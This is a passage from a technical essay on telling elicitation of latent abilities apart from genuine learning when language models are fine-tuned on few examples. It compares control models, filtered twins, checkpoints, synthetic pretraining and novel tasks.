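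Training every weight of the small models and only a rank-1 adapter in the large one is more informative than training a rank-1 adapter in both, because it favors the small models. If a small model did not improve with a rank-1 adapter, the adapter itself might be the reason. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), LoRA recovered most of the gain from full fine-tuning in a 7B model but fell far short in a 3B one, even at rank 128. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti trained models of up to 1.5B by reinforcement learning and found that rank-8 adapters consistently failed.

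### Latent ability or faster learning

"Scale-Dependent Elicitation" concludes that reasoning capabilities "may already be partially latent in larger models". The result partly supports this. If 29 traces could teach competition mathematics to any model, the 7B model should have gained more. A gain from learning where to write the final answer would probably have appeared in the small models too.

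But the 32B model may also have lacked some useful habit, such as checking each step and backtracking after an error, and learned it from 29 demonstrations because it learns faster in general. The 7B model's failure doesn't rule this out, because it is evidence only of how quickly a 7B model learns from these traces.

The researchers could separate the two explanations by writing 29 long worked solutions for an invented procedure of similar difficulty and fine-tuning all three models on them. "Partially latent" is a reasonable hypothesis, but without such a task, the experiment has not tested it against its main rival. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a wider, continuing dispute over whether this kind of training teaches new reasoning or mostly changes how models write.

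### Demonstrations that small models cannot use

The same 29 traces may not be equally useful to every model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on solutions to problems from a training set of 7,500. One version of the data had long solutions from a reasoning model, with a good deal of reflection and backtracking, and the other had short, direct solutions. These are the average scores of the Qwen2.5 models on five mathematics tests after training:

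| Model size | Long solutions | Short solutions |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Models of 3B and below did better with short solutions, while larger ones did better with long solutions. The Llama models showed the same split. The gap between the 32B and 1.5B models is 46 points with long solutions and 25 points with short ones, so almost half of the apparent effect of size with long solutions depends on how the demonstrations were written.

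Luo and colleagues offer a good explanation: their Qwen models quickly learned to write long answers, and a longer answer has more room for errors. After fine-tuning on 8,000 traces, the share of answers that included self-reflection rose from under 5% to about 75%. In the 1.5B and 3B models, those answers were about 2,000 tokens longer than the others.

Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects an error. It will finish a 10-step solution correctly about 90% of the time, but a 60-step solution only 55% of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it will finish the 60-step solution correctly 94% of the time. Writing longer solutions can therefore hurt a weak model while barely lowering a strong one's accuracy, and the strong one may gain far more from checking its work.

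Luo and colleagues tested this on generated arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations, which avoid the complications of real mathematics problems. The 7B model could do much of this arithmetic before training, but after training on 8,000 traces its accuracy fell by 30% and its average answer grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens. A small or negative gain in a control model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, since fine-tuning can also hide an ability it has.

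Prior knowledge seems to matter as well as size. Li and colleagues also tried a 1.5B Qwen model already specialized in mathematics, and the disadvantage of long solutions was much smaller than in the ordinary 1.5B model. This mildly supports the latent-ability account of the 29-trace result, because it suggests that a model needs some mathematical knowledge before it can benefit from a long trace. It doesn't show that this knowledge must include the target ability itself.

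The layout of the data can matter even when its content stays the same. In 2024, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, to choose chess moves. Some prompts gave the game so far as one block of standard chess notation, while others gave each move as a separate chat message. Small changes in the wording of the instructions made a large difference before fine-tuning but little afterwards. However, the models that received separate messages continued to make more illegal moves after fine-tuning than those that received a single block.

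This was a single model, now several generations old, and more training might have closed the gap. Its pretraining data probably included many games in the standard notation, which would make that layout easier to learn from. An evaluator may mistake the effect of the layout for a difference in ability if the layout was common in the target model's training data but not in the control model's, or if the larger model handles an awkward layout better.

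The obvious remedy is to prepare several versions of the data, with long and short solutions and at least two layouts, train every model on each version, and compare each model's best curve. In the results from Li and colleagues, the best scores are 73.0 for the 32B model and 34.2 for the 1.5B model. The difference is still almost 39 points, so poorly suited demonstrations explain only part of the gap. Mixtures are also worth trying. A 3B model scored 40.3 when trained on long solutions, 43.4 on short ones, and 45.9 on a mixture of one part long to four parts short.

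### Floors and ceilings

A test can fail to show a gain if it is too hard or too easy for one of the models. In the same experiments, the 1.5B model scored zero on AIME problems after training on either long or short solutions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it scored 63.8 with long solutions and 71.7 with short ones, so the choice of data did affect it. GSM8K was too easy to show the difference for the 32B model, whose two versions scored 94.9 and 94.3 on it but 40 and 10 on AIME.

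A score of zero is especially misleading. If fine-tuning raised a small model's chance of solving each AIME problem from 0.1% to 1%, that would be a tenfold improvement, but the model would still fail all 30 problems about three times in four. Generating many answers to each problem makes such a change visible. The evaluator should also include easier and harder items and report them separately, so that every model has some items it can solve and room to improve. Even then, a rise from 20% to 30% may not represent the same improvement as a rise from 85% to 95%, and the choice of score scale affects any estimate that combines several models.

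### When the small model has the ability too

If a 7B control model gains as quickly as the 32B target, that would normally suggest that the examples can teach the task, but the 7B model may already have had the ability. It was probably pretrained on much of the same text, and an ability latent in the largest model of a family may also be latent in smaller ones. "Quantifying Elicitation" found the same relationship between the number of trained parameters and the recovered performance across model sizes and families, which suggests that small models often have latent abilities that fine-tuning can elicit.

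If the control model already has part of the ability, the evaluator will underestimate how much the target model knew before fine-tuning, and this error is less visible. Suppose a small model would need 5,000 examples to reach the target score with no relevant knowledge, but only 500 with partial knowledge. If the target model needs 50, the evaluator who uses the model with partial knowledge will find a tenfold difference instead of a hundredfold one.

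Before any fine-tuning, evaluators can look for signs of the ability in the control model by trying many prompts and sampling many answers to each. If they find some, they can move to a still smaller model, which is less likely to have the ability but more likely to struggle with the demonstrations. A control close to the target in size is more likely to have the ability already.

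## Models of the same size with different pretraining

An evaluator can rule out the effect of size by choosing a control model with as many parameters as the target. If the two also share an architecture, any difference in how many fine-tuning examples they need must come from their training. Such a difference doesn't by itself show that the target already had the ability. Pretraining gives a model knowledge of particular tasks, but it also teaches it to read, copy and pick up patterns, and a control model that missed some of this will learn many tasks more slowly.

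Suppose the target model reaches criterion with 50 examples and the control model needs 5,000. The ratio between them has two parts:

$$\frac{N_{\text{control}}}{N_{\text{target}}}=K\times G$$

$K$ is the factor due to the target model's knowledge of the task, and $G$ is the factor due to every other difference between the models. If weaker general skills slow the control model tenfold, $G$ is 10, and only the remaining factor of ten is evidence of a latent ability. A $G$ above 1 makes the target model's prior knowledge look larger than it is, and a $G$ below 1 makes it look smaller. The evaluator observes only the product $KG$, so the best control model is the one with $G$ closest to 1.

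### Filtered twins

A model pretrained on a filtered version of the same corpus comes closest to this ideal. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the whole corpus and the others after removing documents related to a sensitive area of biology. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, removing 8.42% of the main corpus and 9.36% of the data for the final training stage. In that final stage, a milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the keyword list would have dropped.

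The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, including the non-biology parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered topics. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

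A second experiment in the same paper is more useful for distinguishing elicitation from teaching. O'Brien and colleagues took the unfiltered model and suppressed its knowledge of the same topics with circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal activity is scrambled when those topics come up. They then fine-tuned the suppressed model and the filtered models on general Wikipedia text. The suppressed model quickly recovered the knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Text unrelated to the topics could hardly have taught the suppressed model about them, so it must have kept the knowledge in latent form.

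The filtered models also did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they could read and use material on the subject but lacked the facts. Any evaluator with a filtered twin should run this kind of open-book test, because a twin that fails it has lost more than the target knowledge.

Even a good twin differs from the unfiltered model in more than the target knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, so they also removed some harmless biology. A model with less background in biology will probably learn the target topics more slowly, which pushes $G$ above 1. To limit this, the milder version replaced the documents removed from the final stage with harmless ones that had also contained the keywords, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. The filtered models were also trained on a little of their data twice to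 reach 550 billion tokens, though this probably matters less. Documents that the filter missed lower $G$, because they leave the twin with some of the target knowledge.

Test scores can mislead in the same direction if the twin learns to guess. On the original four-option test of the filtered topics, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version that scores each answer without showing the model the alternatives. Even so, scores often went up when they trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about the topics. False documents should not teach true facts, so the researchers suspect the models learned to exploit shortcuts in the tests.

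*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a way to measure how far a filtered model falls behind on the removed subject. It compares the compute $C_f$ used to train the filtered model with the compute $C_b$ at which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss on that subject. If $C_b/C_f$ is 0.01, the filtered model is only as good on the subject as an unfiltered model trained with a hundredth of the compute.

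In these experiments, loss on the removed subject fell as a power of compute, with a smaller exponent for filtered models ($\alpha_f$) than for unfiltered ones ($\alpha_b$). Setting the two losses equal gives

$$\frac{C_b}{C_f}\propto C_f^{\,\alpha_f/\alpha_b-1}$$

The exponent on the right is negative, so filtered models fall further behind as compute grows. If $\alpha_f$ were 90% of $\alpha_b$, a hundredfold increase in compute would multiply the ratio by about 0.63. Comparing small twins may therefore underestimate how much the removed material contributes to a large model.

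Twin models work much better for studying some abilities than others. A filter can find documents about a topic, but a keyword list probably couldn't find the text that teaches a model to check its own reasoning, because that habit could come from almost any text. Making a twin also means paying for a second pretraining run. A developer can do this at a modest scale, but an outside evaluator usually has to use existing models.

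### Earlier checkpoints of the same model

Some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during pretraining. An earlier checkpoint has the same size, architecture and tokenizer as the finished model, but was trained on only the first part of the same data. The evaluator does not have to pretrain it.

Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. For each task, they trained every checkpoint for three epochs on 6,000 examples. They also tested each checkpoint before fine-tuning, with four worked examples in the prompt.

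One of the tasks was MNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Scores before fine-tuning stayed flat throughout pretraining. Fine-tuning greatly improved every checkpoint, and later checkpoints scored higher afterward. Sun and Dredze conclude that the model had been learning something useful for the task that it could not express without fine-tuning.

The result fits that claim about latent ability. But later checkpoints had also been trained on more text. They may have had no more latent ability than the early ones to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and instead learned more from the same 6,000 examples. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the researchers fixed the number of epochs and recorded each checkpoint's final performance instead of how fast it improved. They acknowledge that checkpoints from different stages may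 converge at different speeds. They also describe the gains inconsistently, writing first that earlier checkpoints gained more from fine-tuning and then that the benefit kept growing until about step 424,000.

On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, scores by contrast rose early in pretraining, and fine-tuning did not improve them at any checkpoint, even the early ones that did badly. The researchers had fine-tuned on a general set of instructions instead of HellaSwag examples, so those early checkpoints might have improved with training on the task itself. The result therefore does not establish that pretraining alone had already made the model's ability usable.

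Since an earlier checkpoint has weaker general skills, $G$ will usually be above 1, and it grows as the checkpoint gets earlier. The prompt format can increase $G$ further. Sun and Dredze found that early checkpoints did well only if the test used the same format as the fine-tuning data, whereas later ones also handled a differently worded instruction. Changing the format between training and testing will therefore make the early checkpoint appear to learn more slowly than it does.

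Two factors can have the opposite effect. Training data is usually shuffled, so an early checkpoint has probably been trained on some material relevant to the target task and may already have part of the ability. And if long pretraining makes weights harder to change, as Hernandez and colleagues suggested for their smallest models, the early checkpoint may even learn faster.

In some models, the checkpoint from just before the final stage of training is a better choice. O'Brien and colleagues, like many developers, ended with an annealing stage, which used 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens to train on a richer mix of instructions and specialist text. If most of the relevant material enters in such a stage, the checkpoint before it lacks most of that material but, in their model, has had about 91% of the training. The evaluator would need the developer to disclose what the stage contained.

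### Pretraining on synthetic or nonsense data

An evaluator can keep a model from acquiring any knowledge of the target task by pretraining it on meaningless sequences. The model learns no facts or language, but it does learn to process sequences, which accounts for a surprisingly large share of the benefit of pretraining.

Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, worked with T5-Small, a model of 60 million parameters. They pretrained it on artificial tasks and then fine-tuned it on six real ones. In their simplest useful task, called Set, the model copies a string of random tokens but leaves out repeats, so "a a c b a b" becomes "a c b". They compared the result with a randomly initialized model, whose weights start as random numbers, and with the ordinary T5-Small, which Google had pretrained on web text. These are the scores after fine-tuning:

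| Task | Fine-tuning examples | Random weights | Set | Web text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| News summaries | 10,000 | 18.9 | 32.8 | 35.8 |
| Commands to logical form (MTOP) | 17,000 | 38.6 | 71.7 | 81.0 |
| Questions to database queries (WebQSP) | 2,700 | 28.2 | 72.2 | 83.1 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 87,000 | 17.2 | 48.3 | 77.5 |
| Java to C# | 10,000 | 57.0 | 59.4 | 61.6 |
| Predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction | 40,000 | 39.2 | 40.9 | 43.1 |

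Wu and colleagues calculated what share of the gap between random weights and pretraining on web text each task closed. Set closed 65% on average. LIME, a more elaborate collection of puzzles about rules and substitutions, closed 67%, and copying the input unchanged closed 46%.

Some of this benefit did not depend on what the model had learned. The researchers measured the mean and spread of the weights in each part of a synthetically pretrained model, then gave a new model random weights with the same means and spreads. This destroyed anything stored in the arrangement of the weights, but starting from these random weights still closed 39% of the gap. Changing only the starting value of the parameters that rescale signals before each attention layer closed 21%.

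A model pretrained on nonsense is therefore a much fairer control than one with random weights. On the database-query task, the model pretrained on web text scored 55 points higher than the one with random weights, but the Set model, whose pretraining data contained no English, gained 44 of those points. At most the remaining 11 could reflect knowledge of language or of the task. The models were small and fine-tuned on thousands of examples, and the scores were measured at the end of fine-tuning, so these figures don't translate directly to learning speed in a modern model.

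A model pretrained on synthetic data still lacks nearly everything it needs for a task written in English. Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025), in *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, pretrained models of 8 million parameters on three languages made of brackets. In the first, pairs of brackets nest properly. In the second they may cross, and in the third each short stretch of text also uses its own small set of bracket types. They then fine-tuned the models on simple English stories, starting with the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) and later adding small scaling parameters and the last layer.

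Pretraining on the third language prepared the models best for English. After fine-tuning, their loss on English was 2.0 nats per token, compared with 2.4 for models pretrained on either of the other two languages and 1.2 for a model of the same size trained on English from the start. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.) A model with a loss of 2.0 gives the correct token, on a geometric average, a bit less than half the probability that a model with a loss of 1.2 gives it. On short fill-in-the-gap questions, the average advantage of the right word over the wrong one was 0.23 nats for the best bracket model and 0.44 for the model trained on English. The researchers kept most layers frozen during fine-tuning, which probably explains part of the shortfall.

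$G$ is therefore likely to be well above 1 for a task in ordinary language. The evaluator can reduce the problem by writing the target task in symbols, if the task allows it, or by training the model briefly on natural text. Wu and colleagues found that 10,000 steps of training on Wikipedia closed 77% of the gap, more than any synthetic task did. The ordinary T5-Small had trained for 524,000 steps.

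A model pretrained on nonsense may still learn quickly. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, trained a model of about 300 million parameters on 150 billion tokens produced entirely by artificial generators. Each generator is a small random network of 8 to 32 nodes that update one another and produce one byte at a time. Because every training sequence came from a new generator, the model could not memorize any particular "language" and had to infer each one from the sequence so far.

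They then gave the model Wikipedia text in six real languages, without changing its weights. At the start it needed 8 bits to predict each byte, which is equivalent to random guessing. After a million bytes it needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. The model also learned to predict some mathematical sequences, but it stayed at chance on the binary digits of π, where the preceding digits offer no usable clue.

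This model is relevant to learning without prior knowledge because pretraining gave it a way to learn unfamiliar sequences but no facts about any real language. If a model like this served as the control, it might learn some new tasks faster than the target model, and $G$ could fall below 1. But the model learned only from its context, with frozen weights, and Ghosh and colleagues found that learning from a prompt can follow a different pattern from fine-tuning. The model also isn't completely free of human knowledge about language, because the researchers chose the generators' settings by how well the trained model predicted natural language.

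### Randomly initialized models

A randomly initialized model shares only its architecture with the target. Everything the target gained from pretraining counts as a difference, so $G$ is usually far above 1. Given a few dozen English examples, a large model with random weights will score zero. The evaluator learns nothing from this score, because a model that hasn't learned English would fail whether or not the ability was latent in the target.

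The control is much more informative when the model with random weights reaches criterion, because this shows that the fine-tuning data alone can teach the task. Two tasks in the table above came close to this. On translating Java to C#, the model with random weights scored 57.0 and the model pretrained on web text scored 61.6. On the chemistry task, they scored 39.2 and 43.1. Nearly all of the score on both tasks came from the fine-tuning examples. Someone who saw only the pretrained model's result could easily have thought that pretraining had taught it to translate code.

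The first of these tasks had 10,000 examples and the second had 40,000, so the results are weak evidence about fine-tuning on 50. The starting values of the weights matter too. Wu and colleagues recovered 39% of the benefit of pretraining from the means and spreads of the weights alone, so an evaluator who uses the default random weights may be measuring a poor starting scale as well as a lack of knowledge. Copying the means and spreads from the target model would be a sensible precaution and takes almost no effort.

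### Public models from other families

Most evaluators will end up using another developer's model of about the same size as the control, as in the comparisons of Qwen with Llama and OLMo under reinforcement learning. Such a model can read, follow a prompt and learn from examples. But its data, tokenizer, architecture and training schedule may differ from the target's, and $G$ could be above or below 1.

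Models of the same size can differ greatly in pretraining compute. In the Pythia family, the 6.9B model was pretrained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the 7B models of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 were pretrained on 2 trillion and 4 trillion. A common estimate of pretraining compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives the Qwen model more than 13 times as much as the Pythia model. If the Qwen model learned a task faster, that could simply be because it was trained on more text of every kind. Evaluators who use a public control should match compute as well as size, or check whether the result holds across several model families.

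Developers also prepare their models for tests to different degrees. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied this at scale. It defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the tests during training, such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining or choosing data by its effect on test scores. The term applies even if the model has never seen any of the test questions.

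They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. They divided the models at November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices, and estimated the advantage of the newer models with this equation:

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\epsilon$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $r$ is the score from guessing and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Accuracy stays at $r$ until the logarithm of compute passes $c_e$, then rises at rate $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

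Then they fine-tuned every model on the same data for three epochs. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the advantage of the newer models disappeared. The researchers repeated the comparison on five harder tests with the same fine-tuned models. This is the size of the gap between newer and older models, in percentage points:

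| Test | Before equal fine-tuning | After | Still statistically significant? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 | No |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 | No |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| MMLU Pro (harder, ten options) | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |

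The remaining gaps may come from fine-tuning data that did not match the test. Most of its multiple-choice questions had four options, while MMLU Pro has ten. Cutting MMLU Pro to four options reduced the gap after fine-tuning to 1.6 points, which was no longer significant.

Differences between families shrank in a similar way. Before the extra training, the Qwen 1.5 models were ahead of Llama 2 and Pythia at every level of compute, and every Pythia model was at chance. Afterwards, all three families performed about equally well for their compute. The paper shows this only in plots and gives no number for each family. The result is still a serious reason for caution about public control models, since a Pythia model that looked incapable at first had mostly lacked preparation or compute.

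Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked the explanation by reproducing the effect. They fine-tuned a group of older models on the test task for one epoch, which put them 8.6 points ahead on MMLU and 22.3 ahead on GSM8K of the same models without that training. After both groups received the full fine-tuning, the lead fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark. They also gave newer models their best learning rate while the older ones kept the standard rate, and the MMLU gap stayed within half a point of zero.

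On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had almost no lead when the researchers scored each answer separately by its probability. When the researchers rewrote the same tests as lists of lettered options, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. On MMLU, the lead almost disappeared when the researchers stopped showing the options. So the newer models probably didn't know much more than the older ones, but they were better at answering with a letter.

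### Equal preparation and latent ability

Equal fine-tuning makes comparisons fairer only if it goes on long enough. A model that saw 50,000 similar questions in pretraining will still be ahead after every model trains on another 1,000. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore have to assume that task training saturates, so that more of it eventually stops helping. Older models did catch up, which the researchers take as some evidence that their fine-tuning datasets were large enough.

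But training the models long enough for a fair comparison also hides the evidence that an evaluator needs. Suppose one model reaches 70% on a task after 50 examples and another only after 50,000. After 100,000 examples both score 70%, so their final scores would give no reason to think that the first model had a latent ability or that the second had to learn the task from the data.

The same gain can also have different causes on different tests. For MMLU, the fine-tuning questions came from other tests, and the older models had done about as well as the newer ones when they didn't have to choose a letter, so most of their improvement probably came from eliciting facts they already knew. There is no comparable check for GSM8K. Fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems, or about 200 million tokens, could well have taught the older models to solve word problems, and the scores alone don't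 show how much of the improvement came from learning this skill.

The researchers tested the older models partway through fine-tuning. At first, a model needed about $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations of pretraining compute to do better than chance on MMLU, roughly the amount used for Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 examples, it needed only about $5.6\times10^{20}$, roughly the amount used for Pythia 410M. An evaluator looking for latent ability needs scores from much earlier in fine-tuning, before the slower models catch up.

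## Building tasks the model cannot have known

Every control model differs from the target model in something besides the target ability. Fine-tuning the target model itself on a novel task avoids this problem. The evaluator must then ensure that the model does not already know the task, and that the task is about as hard as the target task would be for a model without the target ability. It is fairly easy to make a task novel, but its difficulty never matches exactly.

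No task is new in every respect, because the model must already be able to read the prompt and recognize what counts as an answer to learn anything from a few dozen examples. The task only has to be new in the content that the model cannot work out from general skills and must learn from the training examples.

### Five kinds of novel task

The simplest task of this kind is a random lookup table, which assigns each prompt an arbitrary answer. One entry might pair "velvet 14" with "copper". An answer chosen uniformly at random from 16 options contains $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, so a table with 128 independent entries contains 512 bits.

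If the entries in a lookup table are independent, the taught pairs give no information about the others, so no learner can beat guessing on held-out entries. The evaluator can only test whether the model remembers entries from the training file, perhaps with reworded prompts. For the same reason, Donoway and colleagues get an excess description length near zero for random labels, since that measure counts only information that generalizes. A lookup table is a fair comparison for a target task such as vocabulary, where the model has to memorize each item, but a poor one for programming.

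Invented facts about invented people are closer to ordinary knowledge. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used a public dataset of such facts, for example that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 3,600 examples. For some people, the name always came before the description. When the model had to pick the right name for one of those descriptions after fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero, although it did almost perfectly with the whole dataset in its prompt.

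An evaluator who tests such facts in the reverse direction could wrongly conclude that the model learned nothing. Test questions should change the wording but keep the direction used in training, unless the target task also requires reversals.

Artificial languages can test rules as well as facts. The formal languages that Ghosh and colleagues used have a grammar but no meaning. Lampinen and colleagues built a language with meaning by taking a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and replacing every noun, verb and adjective with a nonsense word. For example, "dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded, so dogs are warm-blooded" becomes "gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, so gruds are rony."

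The words are new, but the structure comes from the real world. A model that picked up enough clues to match gruds with dogs might fill in other facts from memory. Generating the hierarchy at random too would be a safer way to measure general learning speed.

Another option is to keep a familiar rule and alter its conventions. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that does this with the 81 sums of two numbers from 1 to 9. Under one of its rules, the answer is the usual sum plus 18 if the first number is at least as large as the second, and plus 9 otherwise. So 5 + 3 gives 26, but 3 + 5 gives 17. The model trains on 57 of the sums, and the other 24 are held out.

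Altered rules can bias the measurement in either direction. Knowing addition helps the model, and under the toolkit's simpler rules, which add the same constant to every sum, it has little to learn except the constant. But the model also has to stop answering 8 to 5 + 3, which slows learning. Marques and colleagues repeat each example in the training file because a single exposure is not enough to override what the model learned in pretraining.

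Altered facts have the same problem. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, considered training on invented facts and decided against it. If a model knows that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, teaching it "London" tests how it updates a fact rather than how it learns a new one. Facts about invented people avoid this conflict, but they resemble only a small share of the new facts a model encounters, most of which concern subjects already familiar to it.

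Finally, an evaluator can assign hidden values to ordinary tokens and have the model operate on them. Huang and colleagues did this with items such as "address analyze pony", which they inserted into OLMo's pretraining. The evaluator can calculate how much a model has to learn for this kind of task.

### The minimum number of examples

Suppose the evaluator puts 100 tokens in a random order. There are $100!$ possible orders, so specifying one of them takes

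$$\log_2(100!) \approx 525 \text{ bits}$$

Each training example names two tokens and gives a yes-or-no answer about which comes first. There are at most $2^{524}$ possible sets of 524 answers, which is fewer than the number of possible orders, so at least two orders would produce the same answers. Therefore, no model of any size can reliably determine the whole order from fewer than 525 comparisons.

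The calculation assumes that whoever picks the pairs does not use the hidden order. Someone who knew the order could list the 99 pairs of neighbors from first to last. A learner who knew about this arrangement could then work out the full order from those pairs alone, because the choice of pairs would supply the missing information.

With random pairs, the learner needs many more than 525 comparisons. It has to see all 99 neighboring pairs, because no other comparison shows which of two neighbors comes first. On average, that takes about 4,900 of the 4,950 possible pairs.

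Few evaluators would require a model to learn the whole order, and a lower criterion requires much less information. A model that had learned only which fifth of the order each token belonged to, and guessed when two tokens fell in the same fifth, would score about 90% on random pairs. Sorting 100 tokens into five equal groups takes about 219 bits, so the minimum needed to reach 90% is no higher than that.

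The floor can produce a large ratio on its own. Suppose the target model reached criterion on the target task after 50 examples, and the evaluator divides the number of comparisons it needs to learn the whole order by 50. It will need at least 525 comparisons, so a ratio of 10.5 or more was certain before the experiment began, even if the model knew nothing about the target task. Only the number of comparisons above the floor can vary with the model.

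One remedy is to use a smaller task. An order over 12 tokens carries about 29 bits, but it has only 66 pairs to divide between training and testing. Another is to use labels that carry more information. In modular addition over 100 tokens, each answer is one of the 100 tokens and carries up to 6.6 bits, which lowers the minimum number of examples to 79.

### When the model knows the operation

Modular addition has a different drawback. A pretrained model may already know it, because clocks work this way (five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock) and programs often use it. A model that already knows it only has to learn which value each token represents.

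Knowing that the task is modular addition greatly reduces what a learner has to learn. The complete table for 100 tokens has 10,000 entries, and if each entry were an independent choice among 100 answers, the table would carry about 66,000 bits. A learner that knows the rule needs at most the 525 bits that assign values to the tokens. It can also work out the answers for pairs it has never seen, which would be impossible if the entries were unrelated.

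Fine-tuning on this task is therefore partly elicitation. The examples teach the model the assignment, but they also show which of the operations it can already perform it should use. The small OLMo models may have had to learn the operation as well, so their results are weak evidence of how quickly a large finished model would learn the same task.

Comparison relies on prior knowledge too, since "smaller than" is familiar, but almost any target task draws on something that basic. The same concern applies to RandomCalculation, a set of randomly generated arithmetic expressions, because solving these new expressions still takes familiar arithmetic. It also applies to the "derivatoids" of Lampinen and colleagues, an invented procedure that transforms expressions much as taking a derivative does, so a model that has learned calculus has a head start.

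If familiar operations make a novel task easy, the evaluator will overestimate the model's general learning speed and may miss a latent ability in the target task. The evaluator can check for this by training the model on two versions of the novel task with the same tokens, number of labels and training-set size. One version uses a familiar operation such as modular addition, and the other uses randomly drawn rules. If the model learns the familiar version five times faster, that gap is a rough estimate of how much its knowledge of the operation helped.

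Marques and colleagues also pair every rule with a control that has no rule. For the rule that depends on the order of the two numbers, they shuffle the same 81 answers among the sums. The answers are just as varied, but the model cannot infer the held-out ones from the training examples. Any correct answers on the control's held-out sums must come from luck or earlier knowledge, so accuracy on those sums is a better baseline than zero.

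If a model gets 12 of 24 held-out sums right, the exact 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 29% to 71%. Researchers can generate thousands of test items for most novel tasks, so there is little reason to use so few.

### Making sure the task is new

The best way to ensure that content is novel is to draw it at random after the model's training has ended. The chance that a random order over 100 tokens already appears in a corpus is negligible. But this makes only the particular order new, not the idea of an order. Drawing at random from a small set also does little to ensure novelty. A cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places has only 25 versions, and the web contains explanations of all of them.

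Training can continue long after pretraining. Developers often add further rounds before release, and any of these could include published test material, so public datasets lose their novelty with time. The file about Daphne Barrington was already public when Lampinen and colleagues used it, and it may be in the training data of models that finished training later. Evaluators should generate new content for each model they test and keep it private until they finish testing.

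If the content already exists or its novelty is in doubt, the evaluator can search the pretraining corpus. This is possible for OLMo, whose corpus is public, but not for most commercial models. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) instead estimated a model's exposure to medical terms by counting how often the terms and their codes appear in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. These counts are useful for ranking terms by familiarity, but a term missing from the archive could still appear elsewhere on the web. Even a complete search for exact strings would miss translations, paraphrases and the same rule written in different symbols.

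Many researchers also test the model before fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues found that the model scored near chance on their questions before fine-tuning, and took this as a sign that its pretraining data did not contain them. This check is useful because a score well above chance would mean that the model knows the material or that the questions contain a shortcut. But a score at chance does not prove novelty, just as a failed prompt does not prove that the target model lacks the target ability, which is why these controls are needed.

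Gekhman and colleagues showed how much a single answer can miss. They asked PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, factual questions using ten different prompts, and recorded the most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. On 17% of the questions, the most likely answer was wrong under all ten prompts, but at least one sample was right. On an ordinary test, the model would have scored zero on these questions, and researchers would have wrongly classed the facts as new.

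The model never produced the right answer for another 36% of the facts, which Gekhman and colleagues classed as unknown. This classification seems mostly correct, because after fine-tuning on other facts, the model correctly answered at most 3.2% of the unknown ones in the test set.

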